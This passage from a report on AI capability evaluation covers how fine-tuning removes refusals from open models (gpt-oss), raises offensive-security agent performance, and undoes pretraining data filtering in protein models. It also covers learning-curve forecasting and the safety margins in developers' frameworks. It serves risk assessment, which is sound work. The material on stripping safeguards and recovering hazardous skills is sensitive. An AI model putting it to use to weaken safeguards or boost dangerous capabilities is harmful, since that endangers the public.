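Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Without browsing or fine-tuning, two of these scored 74.4% and 76.8% on long answers, higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than all three on both protocol tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would do limited additional harm.

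Nobody had fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them. That bias makes OpenAI's conclusion about additional harm more plausible, but it doesn't show that the absolute level of danger is low. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that open models could cross a threshold through a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last.

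### Small returns in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests measure skill more cleanly because the released model never refused them. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver finds a string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Its score on professional-level challenges kept out of training rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

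Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger internal model raised the score by at most four points, as did software that proposed several actions at each step and chose the best. On five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of mistakes the model made. It managed its time badly, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses that its earlier RL had already worked on. That fits power-law learning, in which another 264 challenges add little for a model that has already had a lot of practice.

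Other readings are possible. In Zhuo and colleagues' study, openly available models gained up to 9.9 points from training on 486 worked security exercises, perhaps because they started with less of this practice. A model that scores zero before and after training may have learned nothing, or it may be in the slow early part of an S-curve.

Newer models soon made large gains. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a common security benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. No model before Mythos had completed it. This simulation was different from OpenAI's five, but the result suggests that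 the zeros of 2025 were not a lasting limit.

An attacker can also start from a better model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The same applies in biology, where SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. A two-point gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss is therefore a poor estimate of what someone could reach a year later, even if the same training still added only two points.

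### Cyber agents on a fixed budget

While OpenAI assumed a rich attacker, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assumed one with only eight hours on a single H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The agent ran on a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion weights and had to improve without help from people or stronger models. It solved 58% of 36 test challenges from a high-school competition at the first attempt. The best use of the budget raised that score to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

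Most of that gain came without training. In the most effective method, the model rewrote its own prompt after each failure and tried again, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The baseline allowed only one attempt. The comparison is reasonable for a target that an attacker can copy and attack repeatedly, such as a downloaded program. Wei and colleagues separately score live systems that lock an account after a few failures, where the comparison doesn't apply.

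They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to other challenges. Five passes over these solutions improved its results on the test set. Ten passes made its answers less varied, so it solved fewer challenges when it had many attempts at each. Collecting solutions and tuning the training also used a lot of compute, so retrying was a better use of this compute budget, though training could be better with a larger one.

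Both groups give a formula for the gain from retrying. Wei and colleagues cite one in which the success rate after k attempts is

exp(−ak^−b),

where a and b are positive constants. This is the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues found in mathematics problems. Wallace and colleagues instead fitted

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts failing in similar ways. From this they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

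The choice of formula can greatly change the prediction. Suppose a model solves 20% of challenges with one attempt and 45% with 12. Both formulas can match those two scores exactly, but Wallace and colleagues' formula predicts that the model will reach 75% after 100 attempts, while the other predicts about 450. Their estimate of 367 is uncertain for the same reason.

### Half the data and none of it

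After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss and o4-mini, o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss in biology. They had expected it to do better because the two models have similar general abilities, but OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size in gpt-oss's pretraining and had made no such cut for o4-mini. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what you would expect from its general scores.

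This seems to conflict with the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models trained on filtered data scored near chance. The two results are compatible if performance depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If a model gains ten points each time its biology data grow tenfold, halving the data would lower its score by about three points, which is hard to detect on tests whose confidence intervals are several points wide. Cutting the data to a thousandth would lower it by 30 points.

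Halving a dataset also rarely removes a fact completely. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is one in 1,024. If the developer deletes 99%, the chance is 90%. A filter that targets the subject is more likely to remove the fact, because it removes those ten documents together.

The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is not a controlled experiment, because the models may differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The logarithmic relationship supports this if the attacker only restores the missing half. It is less reassuring about material that the developer removed entirely, and Wallace and colleagues list restoring such documents as a possible source of further gains.

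### Protein models retrained on withheld data

The most detailed measurements come from smaller, specialised models. A protein language model reads sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation affects a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then fine-tuned the models trained without viral proteins on those proteins, until each model matched one of the same size trained on the unfiltered data.

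Filtering worked at first, lowering the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 in the largest model (3 billion weights) while barely changing performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning then reversed the loss with little compute. The table gives the compute, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each), needed for full recovery.

| Weights | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of mutations |
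|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The largest amount of compute, 24 exaFLOPs, costs $79. The low values for mutations in the smaller models mean little, because filtering had not significantly harmed that skill in models with fewer than 650 million weights.

When the model grows 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the training needed to recover sequence prediction grows at least 32-fold. Larger models improved faster per training step, but filtering had reduced their performance more, so they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in language models, so an evaluator can't assume that the training needed to undo a filter changes with size in the same way for every kind of model.

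The price also excludes finding the data, which costs little for proteins because most relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on text cost only about $50 in compute. Obtaining suitable text was the harder part.

Withholding 42 times as much data (4.8% of the entries instead of 0.11%) made the damage to viral sequence prediction only 1.6 times as large in the 650-million-weight models. Most of the damage was in proteins that even the narrowest filter removed, so the choice of data to withhold can matter more than the amount. Recovery also varied widely between groups of proteins. In models of this size, some groups had recovered by the first measurement, while another took nearly seven times as much compute or more.

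Training on harmless data also restored part of the skill. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. This is direct evidence that training on permitted data can improve a model's skill in a restricted subject, though the unfiltered model gained more from the same training and stayed ahead.

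An earlier group fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data, and improved some of its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows what share of the missing skill the fine-tuning restored. Their own tests measure predictions about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet relates those predictions to the ability to cause harm.

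### Could these data tell a power law from an exponential?

Mostly not. The main published results cover too few amounts of training, or measure the wrong thing.

| Study | Measurements during training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, biology | One plotted run | Mostly shows refusals ending |
| Wallace and colleagues, cybersecurity | Before and after | Gain smaller than the noise |
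| Wei and colleagues, self-training | 0, 5 and 10 passes | Three points and 36 test challenges |
| Maiwald and colleagues, proteins | Every 500 steps for 5,000 steps, but only four in the largest model | Few points before recovery |

A few more measurements would not have been enough to distinguish the exponential law from the power law in the language-model studies, because their tests are too small. For the earlier invented model with a ceiling of 90%, the exponential law predicts a score of 57% after 4,000 examples and the power law predicts 53%. A score in that range has a standard error of about eight points on Wei and colleagues' 36 challenges and 4.8 points on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA. An evaluator could not tell the laws apart at that stage with either test, even if they knew the ceiling.

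The protein models come closest, because their loss is averaged over more than a thousand sequences and is therefore much less noisy than a score on 36 challenges. But the two smallest models had recovered by the first measurement, and the 150-million-weight model by about the third. Only the 650-million-weight model has enough measurements to show a reasonable part of the curve, with roughly eight up to recovery, and it comes from a single pretraining run. Its loss is also averaged over many protein families, which could make separate exponentials look like a power law. Measuring every 50 steps and fitting each family separately would be a better test, and would probably add little to the compute needed to train the models.

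## How far a fitted curve can be trusted

A curve can fit every measurement so far and still be wrong about the next one. A fairer test is to fit the curve to scores from small training sets and record its prediction for a larger set before looking at that score. Viering and Loog recommend splitting a learning curve's points this way because a formula with enough constants can fit the noise in its own data. Khatri and colleagues' RL forecasts passed a test of this kind over a doubling of compute.

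A forecast should also beat a simple guess. People often fit curves to pick the learner that will do best on the full data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) point out in *LCDB 1.1*, a paper about a large database of learning curves, that the fitted formulas often do no better than choosing whichever learner is ahead at the last measurement. Lin and colleagues' method did beat that rule on language models.

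### Four points and three forecasts

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples and tests each version on 50 tasks. The error rates, meaning the share of tasks each version fails, are 0.70, 0.60, 0.514 and 0.441. These figures are invented to lie exactly on a curve. A real test of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, would give multiples of 0.02. The threshold is a success rate of 70%, so the error rate has to fall to 0.30.

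At least three laws describe these results well:

- a power law, 0.70 × (n/100)^−0.222, on which each doubling of the examples cuts the error by 14.3%
- a power law with a floor, 0.20 + 0.503 × (n/100)^−0.351, on which the model never learns a fifth of the tasks
- an exponential law, 0.45 + 0.417 exp(−n/196), on which it never learns 45% of them

| Examples | Measured error | Power law | Power law with floor | Exponential law |
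|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 200 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| 400 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| 800 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| 1,600 | not yet run | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.450 |
| Reaches 70% success | | about 4,500 examples | about 10,000 examples | never |

The exponential is within 0.016 of every measurement. For an error rate p, the standard error of a 50-task score is √(p(1 − p)/50), which is about 0.07 here. That is more than four times the exponential's largest deviation, so we cannot tell from these data whether the model would cross the threshold at 4,500 examples or never pass 55%. The plain power law's perfect fit is not evidence for it, because another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given different scores.

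The noise would be a serious problem even if the evaluator knew the plain power law was right. If the errors at the four points are independent, a 68% confidence interval for the crossing runs from about 1,900 to 26,000 examples. With 400 tasks, it narrows to between 3,200 and 7,100. Giving every version the same tasks should help a little, since an unusually hard set then shifts all four points together. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio to predict how useful the benchmark will be for such forecasts.

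The evaluator would learn more from one more run than from any amount of refitting. At 1,600 examples, the predictions of the power law and the exponential differ by 0.072, which is about one standard error on the 50-task test and three on a 400-task test. An evaluator who picked the law closer to the measured score would choose wrongly about 30% of the time with 50 tasks and 7% of the time with 400. Telling the laws apart equally well at 800 examples, where they nearly meet, would take almost 9,000 tasks. But even the 400-task test at 1,600 examples could not distinguish between the two power laws, one of which reaches the threshold with less than half as many examples as the other.

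Suppose the new error rate is 0.378. The exponential's prediction has failed, but a forecaster who prefers an exponential can refit it to all five points. The curve 0.37 + 0.394 exp(−n/430) stays within 0.02 of each point. The supposed ceiling has moved from 55% to 63%, still below the threshold, and it would probably move again after the next doubling. If the true curve is a power law, someone who keeps refitting an exponential will keep finding a ceiling just above the latest result. The forecaster therefore has to write the prediction down before seeing the new result.

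### Which law forecasts best

Which formula did best has depended on how researchers scored them. In their review, Viering and Loog describe a comparison on 121 datasets, in which at least one of several simple formulas fitted the learning curve well in 86 cases. The exponential fitted best in 64 of those and the power law with a floor in 13. However, that comparison scored the formulas only on the points they had been fitted to. In another study, which tested predictions for larger training sets, the power law with a floor did best overall. The most extensive study in the review found that several formulas with four constants often did about equally well. Viering and Loog conclude that no universal formula exists.

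Most of these learners were decision trees and other methods much simpler than a language model, so the ranking may not carry over. The warning about scoring still applies to language models, and also to Evans and colleagues' comparison of human learning curves, which did not test predictions beyond the last trial.

Some curves also have shapes that none of these laws allow. Yan and colleagues measured 24 types of learner on tables of data. About 14% of the curves either got worse at some point as the data grew or improved faster later than earlier. The share was 28% for a standard small neural network. The statistical test was strict but could still have produced up to 5% false alarms. When the researchers fitted a power law with four constants, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that got worse somewhere than on curves that never did.

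About 15% of the curves in the *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, which now includes more modern learners, are badly behaved. This figure is not an estimate for fine-tuned language models. The learners ran on default settings, and rescaling the input data removed much of the neural network's odd behaviour. Still, an evaluator who has seen only a few points on a curve cannot tell whether it is badly behaved.

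### Formulas that can bend

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly together. With one join, or break, it is

y = a + b x^−c₀ × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the error, x is the amount of training, a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. The error above the floor falls as a power law, with exponent c₀ well before the break at d and c₀ + c₁ well after it. A small f makes the change sharp. Each further break adds another factor like the one in brackets. A negative c₁ can make the error rise for a while.

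Caballero and colleagues compared this law with four simpler ones by using each to predict held-out points at larger amounts of pretraining data. It predicted best on 50 of 72 image-recognition curves and 15 of 20 language curves. But it has six constants even with a single break, so four measurements like those above are too few to determine them.

Another approach is to train a model to do the forecasting. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on artificial learning curves. Given the start of a new curve, the transformer predicts a range of probable continuations instead of a single line. They tested it on 20,000 real learning curves.

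*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a prior-data fitted network for scaling curves, trained on 1.6 million artificial curves, some with breaks and some that rise before falling again. The table gives each method's typical error on later points, as an approximate percentage of the true value.

| Method | Image recognition | Language tasks | 192 language-model curves | Curves that worsen, then improve |
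|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor | 8.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Power law with floor and flat start | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Broken power law | 4.1 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adriaensen and colleagues' network | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Lee and colleagues' network | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The broken power law had the largest error of the five formulas that Lee and colleagues fitted to the 192 language-model curves, even though it had easily outperformed the alternatives on Caballero and colleagues' data. Extra flexibility helps when curves really bend, but it can increase the error otherwise.

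An evaluator needs the number of examples at which the model crosses the threshold, and an error of 3% or 4% in the forecast error rate causes a much larger error in that number. On a power law with exponent b, a forecast that puts the error rate too high by a factor of 1 + e puts the crossing too late by a factor of (1 + e)^(1/b). In the worked example b is 0.222, so a 4% overestimate of the error rate leads to a 19% overestimate of the number of examples, and a 10% overestimate leads to one of 54%. With the floor at 0.20, the 4% overestimate leads to one of 38%, because the curve is flatter when it reaches the threshold.

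### Breaks that leave no warning

Lee and colleagues' network gives probabilities, but these don't protect an evaluator against a sudden gain later on. The network was trained to predict that an artificial curve falling at the last visible point would continue in the same way. Lee and colleagues left out cases in which another break was still to come, because almost anything could happen after one and allowing for it would have made the forecasts too vague to use. That choice is sensible for planning an ordinary training run, but the excluded cases are the most important ones when forecasting a hazardous skill.

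Caballero and colleagues show that the early points on a curve may reveal little about the rest. They trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when they gave it results from at least 720 examples, although each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs. When they repeated the exercise on a simulated curve with no noise, they still needed points up to about 415, practically where the steeper fall begins.

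Few evaluators could afford even ten runs per point, and for some skills the result of a single run depends partly on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding that language models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on their random initial weights. The paper followed ten copies of each of five models, with 14 to 410 million weights, and found that skills also appear abruptly and at random during training. Fine-tuned copies all start from the same weights, so chance probably plays a smaller part, but the choice and order of examples still vary. If one fine-tuning run in five acquires a skill, an evaluator who does one run will usually miss it, and one who does five has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once.

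### From loss to test scores

Most research on forecasting test scores concerns pretraining. Lourie and colleagues looked at 46 tests on which another group had compared models' scores with their pretraining loss. On 18 of the tests (39%), the scores followed a straight line once the loss was transformed. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

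Small changes in set-up reversed some of the trends. To compare models pretrained on different text, researchers measure every model's loss on the same extra text. Models pretrained on the RedPajama text collection did better on a question-answering test, at a given loss, than models pretrained on the C4 collection when the extra text was ordinary web pages, but worse when it was computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared results from two research groups that had both pretrained models on C4 but used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On a test of common sense, one group's scores improved cleanly as loss fell, while the other's changed direction. On a third test, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

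These results come from varying the size and pretraining of models, so 39% is not the share of fine-tuning curves that an evaluator could forecast. Fine-tuning trains the tested skill directly, which may make its curves more regular. Lourie and colleagues also reused data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods might remove some of the problems. But fine-tuning does not make a test less sensitive to its prompts or answer options. An evaluator should therefore keep the test format the same from the first run, and not rely on a curve from a similar test without checking it.

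Some of the apparent irregularity in fitted curves comes from poorly chosen training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 4 to 34 million weights and tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest they fitted. At each size they tried random combinations of settings, such as step size, and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not find a usable law relating loss to model size. With 64 they could see the law, but it predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

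Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of training settings. The share of setting combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. A model with billions of weights may therefore need far fewer fine-tuning trials, though nobody seems to have checked this. An evaluator who does only one run per training-set size still can't tell whether a poor result comes from too little data or badly chosen settings. Poor settings also make the model look less capable than it would if the evaluator tried more of them.

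Good tuning did not make long forecasts reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared separate fits, each based on a different sample of 128 runs on the small models. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the floor varied wildly. Such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off. This is a problem for evaluators, who need to know the floor to judge whether a model can ever reach a threshold.

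### Forecasting a skill before any model shows it

If every model scores at chance, there is no curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this for some tests. Prompted models often score at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and then start to improve. Fine-tuning on the task moves that turning point to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. They wrote the score as

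score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, with E = k(ln D)^α + C,

where L is the pretraining loss, B the score at chance and A the rate of improvement after the turning point. E is the loss at which improvement starts after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a later model should begin to succeed without any fine-tuning.

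Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to a model with 3 billion weights, saved at many stages of its pretraining, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, they predicted the turning point to within 0.1 nats, the unit for loss calculated as −ln p. They also left out the later stages to measure how early a forecast could work. Forecasts worked from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear on general knowledge and school mathematics, and about half on grammar and common sense. The mathematics result was shaky because one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

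They also made a forecast that they could not check, because it concerned a larger Llama 2 model than Meta ever released. The largest version of this open model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of the problems in a hard programming test. The forecast was that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The predicted turning point was 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss, so an error of 0.1 nats, which was small enough to count as a success in the main tests, could correspond to a model more than twice as large.

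Later evidence on this method has been mixed. The work on random emergence suggests that two models of the same size can have different turning points, so a single predicted value leaves out real variation between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a finding that supports the use of loss here, which is that models with the same loss tend to have the same skills as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But developers keep changing the data and the training methods. Much of the later progress in programming came through RL, which the formula does not include, and Snell and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might not carry over to models trained in other ways.

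It is still useful to know that if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples raises a model's score above chance on a proxy test today, a somewhat stronger model may do as well with a prompt alone. But a fourfold lead in compute is short. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast across a thousandfold increase, though for skills that were already improving.

### The sources of error, largest first

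No study has measured all of these errors on one fine-tuning problem, so this order is a judgement based on the worked example and the research above.

1. **A break or a better method beyond the last measurement.** This error has no upper limit. For example, Cheng and colleagues' model scored far higher after fine-tuning than its RL curve had suggested it ever could.
2. **The ceiling.** In the worked example, it decides whether the model crosses at 4,500 examples, at 10,000 or never. Only runs long enough for the curve to start levelling off reduce this error much.
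3. **Noise in the test.** With 50 tasks, the crossing could plausibly be anywhere from 1,900 to 26,000 examples even under the right law. This is the easiest large error to reduce, since adding harmless tasks is usually cheap.
4. **Training settings and luck.** Bad settings can hide a law completely in very small models. In large ones the effect is probably smaller than that of a 50-task test, but a skill that only some runs acquire could move this error up the list.
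5. **The extrapolation method.** If the curve has no further breaks, the misses of 2% to 10% that Lee and colleagues measured would shift the crossing in the worked example by roughly 9% to 54%. Switching to the best method removes only part of that.

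## Setting the margin for a capability evaluation

An evaluator with a fitted curve, and some idea of how wrong it could be, still has to decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. One way is to build the margin from five parts, each counted in points of test score:

margin = gain + noise + curve + methods + time.

A model passes if its measured score plus a margin stays below the threshold. The margin includes the improvement that the fitted curve predicts within the most determined trainer's budget. It also includes allowances for the limited number of test tasks, the possibility that the evaluator fitted the wrong type of curve, techniques the evaluator did not try, and changes before the next test.

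Adding the parts of the margin together is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Independent random errors rarely do, so a statistician would normally add their squares and take the square root. But an adversary deliberately chooses the best available method, so an evaluator can't count on a poor choice of method to offset an unlucky error in the test.

### The four-point example with a budget

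In the earlier example, an evaluator fine-tuned a model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, and the threshold was a success rate of 70%. The model succeeded on 56% of tasks after 800 examples. Suppose the most determined trainer could collect 2,000 examples. The power law fitted to the four scores predicts a success rate of 64% after 2,000, a gain of eight points.

The standard error of the 56% score is about 7 points with 50 tasks and 2.5 with 400. An allowance of 1.96 standard errors, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the true score is higher still, adds 14 points or 5. The total is then 78% with 50 tasks, which fails, or 69% with 400, which passes by a single point. (Strictly, the evaluator needs the error of the forecast at 2,000 examples, not of one score. Here the two are almost equal, because pooling four scores reduces the error and extending the curve beyond them increases it again.)

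The remaining factor is better methods. Khatri and colleagues raised a ceiling by nine points with a precision fix in their RL runs. If someone found a change that added as much for this model, the 400-task total would rise to 78% and the model would fail there too. The table shows the same calculation for all three laws that fitted the four scores.

| Law | Forecast at 2,000 examples | With noise, 50 tasks | With noise, 400 tasks | With noise and better method, 50 tasks | With noise and better method, 400 tasks |
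|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 64% | 78% | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| Power law with floor | 62% | 76% | 67% | 85% | 76% |
| Exponential law | 55% | 69% | 60% | 78% | 69% |

Under the exponential law, the model passes on 400 tasks with ten points to spare, so it would still narrowly pass after a nine-point improvement in method. The two power laws give the same verdict in every case. An evaluator who uses the plain power law needs no separate allowance for the choice of curve, because that law already gives the highest of the three forecasts. An evaluator who prefers the exponential law should add nine points in case the power law is right.

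With 50 tasks, noise is the largest part of the margin. With 400 tasks, noise shrinks to five points, while the choice between a power law and an exponential and the allowance for better methods each add nine. The choice of law matters more as the budget grows. At 10,000 examples, the power law predicts 75% and the exponential still predicts 55%.

It is simpler to fine-tune the model on the full 2,000 examples and test it. The margin then doesn't need to include the forecast gain or the uncertainty about the curve. Evaluators need to extrapolate only if the adversary's budget is larger than theirs or if they don't want to create the more dangerous model. But testing at the full budget doesn't measure what an adversary could gain from methods the evaluator didn't use, so in a well-run evaluation of this kind, those methods will often account for the largest part of the remaining margin.

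### How much to allow for better methods

Nine points is a small margin. The table lists some of the method changes described earlier and the share of the gap to a perfect score that each one closed.

| Change of method | Before | After | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that writes a game's rules as a program (GPT-5.6 Sol, public games) | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| Naptime's supporting software (GPT-4 Turbo, memory bugs) | 5% | 71% | 69% |
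| Rewriting the prompt after failures and retrying (security challenges) | 58% | 81% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, against the fitted RL ceiling | 47% | 63% | 30% |
| More precise arithmetic in RL (fitted ceilings) | 52% | 61% | 19% |
| OpenAI's full biology fine-tuning (ProtocolQA) | 26.5% | 28.2% | 2% |

In the four-point example, the model would still fail 36% of tasks after 2,000 examples. A better method would need to remove only a sixth of those failures to raise the success rate to 70%. Every change in the table except the last would do that, even with no allowance for noise.

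These cases probably overstate what an evaluator should expect, since researchers tend to publish the improvements that worked. The largest gains also came from replacing poor software, so an evaluator who already has good software can't expect the same gain. OpenAI's result is closest to the situation a margin is meant for, because a well-equipped team was trying to raise a hazardous skill in a model with a lot of earlier training. It suggests that a margin of a few points may be enough after a very thorough attempt to raise the skill. For a model the evaluator has only prompted, the margin should probably cover a large part of the remaining distance.

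### Score, training budget or time

A margin in score points is the easiest to apply because the evaluator can compare it directly with a test result. But some points are harder to gain than others. Under the fitted power law, the model needs 100 more examples to go from 30% to 40%, but 2,000 more to go from 64% to 69%. A margin in points also loses its meaning if the test changes.

For a model with published weights, training budget is the better unit for the margin, because the trainer's resources are the main limit after release. In the example, the power law crosses the threshold at about 4,500 examples. With 400 tasks, the lower end of the crossing's 95% interval is about 2,400 examples, or 1.2 times the adversary's budget. With 50 tasks, it is about 1,200, well below that budget. The verdicts are the same as before, but this unit shows policy-makers how many examples an adversary would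 have to obtain.

A margin stated in time suits a developer that keeps the weights and can retest or withdraw the model. To convert a training budget into time, the evaluator needs an estimate of how fast the budget grows. Suppose the number of examples an adversary can obtain doubles every year. After six months, it would rise from about 2,000 to about 2,800, and the power-law forecast would rise from 64% to 67%. The one-point clearance on 400 tasks would last only about two and a half months.

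Shah and colleagues give a reason not to state a margin in time alone. Their approach assumes that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of inputs such as compute and research effort, but it does not assume the same about calendar time, because AI may speed up research. If progress accelerates, the same number of months will bring a larger gain in capability, whereas a margin stated as a multiple of training budget will keep its meaning.

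### What the developers commit to

The clearest number is the sixfold "scaling buffer" in Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023, which is no longer in force. The buffer was meant to leave room for a model to be scaled up by that factor before it reached a threshold. The policy also set a three-month interval between tests. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The company could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

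Anthropic also had trouble with the three-month interval. It finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Testing more often reduces the allowance for time, but if it makes elicitation worse, the allowance for methods has to grow.

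Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective from July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also analyse any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must analyse that model within 30 days. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Even a carefully calculated margin therefore doesn't determine which safeguards will follow when a model exceeds it.

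Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the closest match to an evaluation margin in a current policy. For each critical capability level, Google sets a lower "alert threshold" to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the distance between the two a "safety buffer", and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. Google doesn't specify the buffer's size where it introduces the term.

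Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It also checks versions of the model after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment if new abilities could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. These triggers depend on changes to the model, not the date, which makes sense for training that Google does itself. To account for gains that other people might produce, Google tries to test with suitable supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations", a term that may or may not cover further training by outsiders.

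One provision lets Google update an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges the model to be still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but it could also weaken the buffer by letting Google shrink it the first time a model enters it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because supporting software and elicitation techniques keep improving. The company includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but the framework doesn't give their size. Its one concrete example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The size of this margin depends on the evidence, since a noisier test rules out less.

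OpenAI has a second policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, for the risks it considers most serious. The latest public version found is from April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the law adds

Rules in the European Union and California now refer to these policies. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though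 it is unclear what would count as a violation.

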